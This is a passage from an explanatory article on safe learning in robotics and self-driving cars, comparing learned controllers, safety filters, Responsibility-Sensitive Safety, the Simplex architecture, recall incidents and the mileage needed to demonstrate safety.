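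The learner's loss is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, minus what the learner earns. A mistake can reduce the total reward by at most one unit per remaining step, and so by at most T. If the total probability of being diverted into worse states than the mentor's falls towards zero, so does the expected loss as a fraction of T. The learner's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's without any change to the method.

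The guarantee takes effect very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the share of steps with a question and the average loss per step shrink like

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of quantities that describe a state. For the car, n is 2. After a million steps, or 28 hours at ten decisions a second, the share is 10%. Reaching 1% takes 10¹² steps, or more than 3,000 years. With ten quantities, the share after a million steps is still 53%.

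Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the learner can measure perfectly how similar two states are, and recognising unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. They suggest that some recorded data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their current model leaves out bad but survivable experiences, and they would like a learner to learn from these too, as a person does after food poisoning.

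### The part of the boundary that matters

The barrier learner tries to identify every unsafe pair, but a controller doesn't need all of them. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) find that a constraint that keeps a given control policy safe only has to exclude a "critical set", which is a subset of the state-action pairs that would cause failure.

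In the car example, coasting at 20 m/s is unsafe at any distance below 35.3 metres. But a car that starts farther away and never coasts between 33.3 and 35.3 metres won't reach the rest of the unsafe region at that speed. So the constraint only has to be correct in that 2-metre strip, and its output for a car at 20 metres doesn't matter. If the controller already brakes at 60 metres, it never proposes coasting in the strip, so the constraint has even less to exclude.

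A smaller set to exclude doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. The failure signal appears at the obstacle, so a learner with no other information still has to trace it back through the states in between to find the strip.

### Expanding a safe set

A learner can approach the boundary without crossing it if it starts from a safe action and knows how quickly danger can increase. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 60 metres from an obstacle and stops with 26.7 metres to spare. Its engineers know that braking one metre later reduces this margin by at most 1.5 metres, so the car can safely brake 17.8 metres later, at 42.2 metres. It then stops with 8.9 metres to spare, which makes 36.3 metres safe to try. Each trial cuts the margin to a third, so after five trials the car brakes 11 centimetres before the last possible point without ever having crashed.

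This depends on the limit of 1.5 being correct, and the true figure of 1 is within it. If the engineers had assumed a limit of 0.8, the first trial would have been at 26.7 metres, and the car would have hit the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. This also depends on measuring the margin in metres, because a yes-or-no signal wouldn't show it shrinking.

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this idea to tuning a machine's settings. It uses a statistical model to estimate each setting's safety, with a margin of uncertainty, and tries only settings that look safe even under a pessimistic estimate. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) extends this approach to systems with unknown random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind.

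Their learner runs each control many times and estimates the probability that the system will be in the safe region at each moment. This gives it a graded measure of safety even though each run produces only yes-or-no results. The learner also estimates the probability that the system will end somewhere it can be reset. Among the controls for which pessimistic estimates of both probabilities are high enough, it then picks the one it is most uncertain about.

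The method needs at least one control known to be safe and to allow a reset. It also needs the system's behaviour to change smoothly with time, state and control, and an upper limit on how sharply the safety and reset probabilities can change. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every control the learner tries meets the chosen safety level.

That level still allows failures. In one experiment, the learner tried 1,000 controls and used 200 simulated runs to estimate the safety of each. If every control keeps the system in the safe region 90% of the time, up to 20,000 of the 200,000 runs can be outside it at any given moment. Even more runs can leave the region at some point, because different runs may be outside at different times.

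The experiment simulated a point moving in two dimensions through a region of strong disturbances. Stricter safety levels left more controls unexplored. With a required safety level of 90%, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 across all controls, compared with 0.002 when the learner could try anything. Much of this error is probably harmless, because the predicted probabilities fall towards zero far from the data, which makes unexplored controls look unsafe.

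Exploration can also stall before it has found every safe control. A robot that passes a pillar on the left can't switch to passing on the right through small changes, because the routes in between hit the pillar. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that their method may never leave the connected group of safe controls it starts in. They leave abrupt changes to future work, including those that arise when pedestrians and vehicles interact.

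### What takes the place of prior knowledge

| Approach | Source of information | Failures while learning | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier learner (Castellano and colleagues) | Survivable failures, with a free choice of starting state | At most one per state-action pair that can cause damage directly | Many states, or very rare failures |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor, and similarity between situations | Extra risk over the mentor's falls towards zero over long runs | States described by many quantities, or dangers that look familiar |
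| Safe-set expansion (Brogat-Motte and colleagues) | One safe control, and limits on how sharply safety can change | Up to a chosen rate | Abrupt changes, or safe controls separated by unsafe ones |

All three approaches rely on some prior knowledge. The barrier learner needs a list of states fine enough to separate safe from unsafe, the learner with a mentor needs a set of rules that includes the mentor's, and safe-set expansion needs the smoothness limit. If an approach's prior knowledge is wrong, its guarantee no longer holds, and the learner may not detect the error until it fails.

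The best method depends on the machine. Learning from crashes suits a small, cheap drone, although engineers can't set its starting state as freely as they can in a simulator. Safe-set expansion suits a process that engineers can start gently and reset, such as a chemical reactor in its early stages. A mentor suits slow tasks in which a person is already present, such as supervised surgery. Delay matters more in fast tasks such as driving. If a person needs one second to respond, a car travelling at 20 m/s that asks for help 38 metres from the obstacle will be 18 metres away when the answer arrives.

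## Safety envelopes set in advance, and what learning can take over

A safety envelope can stop a car without waiting for a person to answer, because engineers set its limits before the car starts driving. Its protection depends on the engineers' assumptions holding on the road and the car's sensors measuring the situation correctly.

### Ways to enforce an envelope

The simplest safety filter is a shield, which applies a fixed rule to each proposed action. For the braking car, the rule is that the distance d to the obstacle must stay above v²/12. With 35 metres left at 20 m/s, a shield would reject another step of coasting and brake at 6 m/s². With 36 metres left, it would allow the step. This shield does not intervene until the last moment, then brakes as hard as it can.

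A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. It is a margin h(s) that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge, together with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink. One such limit is

h(s′) ≥ 0.9 h(s)

where s′ is the next state, so each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The braking car has the margin h = d − v²/12, and a step of coasting at 20 m/s uses up 2 metres of it. Coasting is therefore acceptable until the margin falls to 20 metres, which happens 53.3 metres from the obstacle. At 43.3 metres, the car has to brake at about 3 m/s², and at 33.3 metres it has to brake at the full 6 m/s². In each step, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which takes little computation. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), predictive safety filters instead search explicitly for safe actions.

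The Simplex architecture adds a second controller. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, is designed for speed and comfort as well as safety. A baseline controller is designed mainly for safety and is simple enough to analyse. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical, and can switch back afterwards. Engineers then have to prove only that the decision module switches in time and that the baseline controller is safe, without proving anything about the advanced controller.

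However, the backup determines how much freedom the advanced controller has. If the braking car's backup brakes at only 4 m/s², the decision module has to take over 50 metres from the obstacle. If the backup can't steer, the module also has to take over from a controller that was about to steer safely around the obstacle. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, calls this an underappreciated problem. The filters are short-sighted because they test the main policy by whether the backup manoeuvre would still work.

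### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known safety envelope for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can rule out every accident. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't escape if the cars around it all steer into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and that it compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

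RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking expected of it. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time, then brakes at b or harder until it stops.

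Suppose the braking car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s². The obstacle isn't moving, so the last term is zero. The car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another 36.75 metres to stop. RSS therefore requires 47 metres, compared with the physical minimum of 33.3. Most of the difference is the distance covered during the response time, and the rest comes from the extra speed.

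If the distance becomes too short, the car must make a "proper response", which here means braking at b or harder after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the safety of the lengthwise rules with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They also generated monitors that compare measured speeds and positions with the mathematical model while a car is driving. If a monitor's condition fails, the proof no longer covers the car's situation.

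The proof doesn't determine the value of B. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the required gap is 22 metres when B is 8 m/s² and 27 metres when B is 10 m/s². If B is infinite, the rear car has to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle and stay 47 metres behind, which the 2017 paper says would prevent a normal flow of traffic. It recommends that regulators choose reasonable values.

### The case for fixing the constraints

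In a 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed that a car learn what to aim for, while fixed constraints limit how it may move. They call the learned part the "Desires". A neural network chooses a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. A planner that involves no learning then looks for the path that best satisfies these aims without leaving the road or coming too close to another car's predicted path.

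They argue mainly that the penalties needed to deter very rare accidents make the training signal too noisy. Keeping the constraints outside the network lets the learner work with ordinary rewards. Negotiation is a good task for learning because, as long as the constraints hold, a wrong guess about whether another driver will yield usually only causes a delay.

A fixed rule is also easier to inspect than a neural network. After a crash, engineers can check whether the car kept the required distance, but they cannot get a comparable explanation from a network's weights. Hasuo adds that a rule with a correct proof stays correct, so the collection of proven rules can only grow. A neural network may lose abilities when it is retrained.

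The 2016 experiment only weakly supports the proposal. It simulated a road where cars from both sides have to cross paths as they merge, and used self-play to improve a network first trained to imitate human drivers. The simulator, planner and imitation data were proprietary, and the paper describes the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The planned paths were also only one second long, too short to keep a car at 20 m/s from entering the region where a crash is unavoidable. RSS, published a year later, accounts for the car's motion until it has stopped.

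Mobileye also has a commercial interest in this division. It sells systems built on RSS, and an accepted definition of blame would limit what manufacturers are responsible for. Mobileye writes in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* that a car following RSS "will never cause an accident". This follows from a definition, since RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly. The company also says it believes such cars would be responsible for accidents at a rate 1,000 times better than human-driven vehicles, but that is a forecast, which a proof about distances can't establish.

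### The case against fixed constraints

The braking distance in the formula depends on the road as well as the car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list conditions that change it, including worn or overheated brakes, tyre pressure, slopes, bends and ice. One of the three worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye, so this is partly internal criticism.

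If tyre grip lets the car brake at 6 m/s² on a flat road, the car can brake at only about 5 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope, because gravity pulls it forward. It then needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. On a flat bend with a radius of 100 metres, turning at that speed uses 4 m/s² of the grip. That leaves about 4.5 m/s² for braking, so the car needs about 45 metres to stop. On a 10% downhill slope covered in ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the brakes can't slow the car at all, so no following distance is long enough.

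The original formula also missed some collisions. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, and both start braking at once, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 3 m/s². The car needs 56 metres to stop and the lorry 67, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the car closes in by 10 metres before their speeds match, so they crash if the gap is any shorter than that. The 2017 proof avoids this case by assuming that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one will. The assumption is safe if B covers every vehicle on the road, but it may fail if engineers try to shorten gaps by estimating how hard the particular vehicle ahead can brake. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula.

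An envelope also relies on perception, which in modern cars is largely learned. If the car measures its speed as 19 m/s when it is 20, RSS requires a distance of 43 metres instead of 47. If a neural network doesn't detect the obstacle, RSS requires no distance at all. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a given probability, and constraints that a controller is only encouraged to respect. The RSS constraint always holds in theory, but with random sensor errors it holds only with some probability, which depends on a learned component. Mobileye addresses this with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect each object, but this redundancy helps only if they don't fail together.

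Someone also has to foresee each hazard. Mobileye applied RSS to 37 types of situation that precede 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles, according to American data from 2004. Those crashes involved human drivers, so the list may omit crashes that only automated cars have. Hasuo notes that each rule covers one scenario and that the number of scenarios is huge. Where no rule applies, the Simplex architecture leaves the advanced controller in control, so the car has no proven protection in the least familiar situations.

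Engineers can cover many of these uncertainties by assuming the worst, but a car that always allowed for an icy hill would hardly be usable. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads and wet slopes, with a separately proven envelope for each. This makes the car less cautious on good roads, but it still has to recognise which region it is in, and the proofs don't cover the case where it gets the region wrong.

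### Learned, fixed and combined filters compared

In most experiments, a fixed filter prevents many of the collisions a learned policy would otherwise have. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added several filters to a learned robot policy that follows written instructions.

| System | Episodes that count as a collision | Episodes with recorded contact |
|---|---|---|
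| No filter | 65.6% | 53.9% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 31.9% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% |
| The paper's shield | 27.3% | 13.2% |

The robot completed its task safely in 29% of episodes without a filter and 50% with the new shield. Overall task completion barely changed. But a collision rate of 27% is far from the safety that a barrier function mathematically guarantees in theory. The comparison with OSCBF is also imperfect, because the two filters used different outlines of the robot's body.

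A filter can make a policy worse at its task by pushing it into situations it never trained on. *SAGE* (2026) measured this with simulated robots that carry a load. A control barrier function cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 steps per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. With the same filter in place, a different training procedure raised the success rate to 71.0% and cut collisions to 0.5 steps per thousand. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses the same problem by training a policy on several ways to complete each task, so that it can continue after a filter forces it off its usual path.

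Some fixed rules work better than others. In the simulations of *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), robots with a rule-based shield collided in 11% of runs and got stuck in 14%. A shield that used a model of the robot's motion cut collisions to 4%, but the robots got stuck in 17% of runs. Robots that had no shield but used a learned model to rank possible actions collided in 9% of runs, slightly less often than with the rule-based shield but more often than with the motion-model shield. Collision rates alone can mislead, though. In another test, a controller that picked actions at random but sent them through a shield collided in only 7% of runs, yet it completed just 31% of its tasks.

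Two safety filters together can prevent more failures than either one alone. *Layered Safety* (2026) compared a filter that plans ahead, a filter that reacts immediately, and the two combined on a four-legged robot that had to avoid rolling balls. The combination avoided the balls most often, both on this robot and on a humanoid. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a simulated car park in which a shield braked earlier and more gently than a standard automatic emergency brake. When both were triggered, the emergency brake had priority.

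Learned filters do best where there is an exact answer to learn. In *FAITH* (2026), one nearly matched an analytical filter on a simple system. Its safety dropped when runs by the backup controller were removed from the training data, probably because the network then had to assess the backup's behaviour without any examples of it. *ConDR* (2026) trains a network to estimate the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability value cautiously. Its tests included simulated aircraft avoiding a pursuer. Its filter had the lowest collision rates of the learned filters compared, and in nearly every test it intervened at most 0.5 percentage points more often than the others. These tests used known equations of motion, so the network was approximating an envelope derived from physics rather than learning one from failures.

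Learning has a clearer advantage when the hazard appears only in a camera image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* simulated a robot in a maze with an obstacle that its other sensors couldn't detect. The researchers adjusted three learned filters to miss the same share of hazards. The filter with an encoder trained only on safety labels blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two, because the encoder kept the information about the obstacle. At one of the tested miss rates, all three blocked the same share of safe actions.

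Learned planners haven't made rules obsolete for driving as a whole. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that many of the best learned planners have trouble matching the reliability of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, in simulations where the car's actions affect what happens next. The paper's own planner, which is also rule-based but replans its route as it drives, beats PDM-Closed by a wide margin.

Training on dangerous scenarios helps some learned planners much more than others. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), it cut one planner's collision rate on a separate set of simulated emergencies from 52.7% to 28.2%, but lowered another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. These emergencies are much harder than ordinary driving, so these rates don't estimate how often the planners would crash on the road. After training, the first planner still crashed in more than a quarter of the emergencies, which are the kind of situation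 a safety envelope is meant to handle.

### What companies put on the road

Several companies now combine a large learned driving model with a separate check. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car with two complete driving systems, a neural network that drives from camera images and a conventional system that is easier to verify. Much as in the Simplex architecture, a further component checks whether the network can handle the situation and, if not, gives control to the conventional system.

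Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described a similar safeguard in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). A large learned model proposes how the car should move, and a separate onboard layer checks the proposal. Mobileye still presents RSS as the formal safety layer of its driving software. Tesla relies most heavily on learning. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that a single network turns camera images into driving commands. In the version Tesla sells to the public, a human driver must supervise the network and take over when it makes a mistake.

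These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often the checks intervene or what would happen without them. Recalls provide some independent information about the failures the checks don't prevent.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted where it would go. A rule about safe distance can't help if the predicted path of the other vehicle is wrong. The second collision also shows that a software fault, unlike a human mistake, is shared by every car in the fleet.

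A Cruise robotaxi's fallback behaviour contributed to a pedestrian's injuries in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions but in this case dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. American law on this is short and familiar, so the hazard was foreseeable and the rule was easy to write down, but the cars didn't apply it reliably. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in October. That month it also began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane while the driving software was active. An investigation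 isn't a finding of fault, but the rule against running red lights could also have been written in advance.

### How many miles it would take to drop the envelope

To remove the fixed layer, a company would need evidence that the learned driver is safe without it. Suppose each mile carries an independent probability p of a fatal crash. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n miles without a fatal crash, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

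In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

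Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reached a lower figure in 2017, partly because they demanded less proof. They assumed one fatal accident per million hours and an average speed of 30 miles per hour, and concluded that a test needs more than 30 million miles. But a car with that accident rate would have a 37% chance of completing 30 million miles without a fatal accident. The rule of three gives 90 million miles for that rate, and 90 billion miles for their own target of one fatal accident per billion hours.

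They also point out that changing one line of the planning code could introduce a new kind of failure, so the test would have to start again. In their view, simulated miles don't solve the problem. A simulator may predict one driving policy's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about the next policy's, because the new policy may confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't include. They doubt that counting a safety driver's interventions is a reliable guide to the rarest accidents.

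Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The miles also come from many versions of the software.

Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues estimated that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the result depends on how well the human crash rates represent driving on the streets its taxis use. A difference this large would still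 be hard to explain by these problems alone.

However, this evidence comes from a learned driver with its safeguards in place, so it can't show how the same driver would do without them or that they are unnecessary.

A company could learn more by recording every time the fixed layer overrides the learned driver, then simulating what the learned driver would have done. If this happened once every 10,000 miles, the company would collect 27,500 cases over 275 million miles. If one in 1,000 would have ended in a death, removing the layer would add 27.5 deaths, about nine times the three expected from human drivers over the same distance. This method can show that the layer is still needed in far fewer miles than waiting for deaths would take. Showing that the layer isn't needed is much harder, because the answer depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces other people's reactions in emergencies.

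### Adjusting the envelope by learning

Learning can set the values in an envelope's formula without replacing the formula. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic movements, estimates braking and acceleration limits for RSS from the recorded paths of nearby vehicles. It does this to avoid the excessive caution that comes from using the same values everywhere.

But ordinary driving contains few emergency stops, so learning from it can lead a car to underestimate the hardest braking to expect. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car learns a B of 6 m/s² instead of 8. The formula then requires a gap of only 13.7 metres instead of 22. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at a relative speed of almost 9 m/s, even though it followed the formula.

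One precaution is to limit how far learning can move a margin. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, do this in a method for scoring the safety of completed drives. A formula gives the time a car should keep between itself and a hazard:

reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + an allowance for uncertainty

A neural network then adjusts this time to the situation, but the typical value must stay between half and twice the formula's result. The researchers report that the scores agree better with recorded collisions than earlier measures do, and also distinguish safe from risky drives among those that ended without a crash.

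The method only scores drives afterwards, but a similar limit could apply to a filter. For the braking car, with a half-second reaction time and no allowance for uncertainty, the formula gives 3.8 seconds. The network could shorten this to 1.9 seconds, or 38 metres at 20 m/s. That is enough for the 33.3 metres of braking, but the car needs 43.3 metres in total if it holds its speed while reacting. A bounded adjustment can therefore still permit a crash if the bound is too loose.

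Learning is safer to use when it can only add caution. A car could keep the fixed distance rule and also brake whenever a learned filter detected a hazard that nobody had written a rule for, such as a load about to slide off a lorry. If the filter missed the hazard, the car would be no less safe than with the fixed rule alone, as long as nobody had loosened that rule because they expected the filter to help. False alarms would still make the car brake unnecessarily.

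There is much less evidence for letting a learned component relax a limit. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. RSS requires a distance of 47 metres in the first case and 84 in the second. A camera that recognises dry roads could shorten the required distance by 37 metres most of the time. But if the camera mistakes a wet road for a dry one, and the car starts to respond only 47 metres from an obstacle, the car can hit the obstacle at almost 15 m/s. To justify the shorter distance, engineers would need to know how often the camera makes that mistake on the roads where the car will drive, including the kinds of wet road that seldom appear in its training data.
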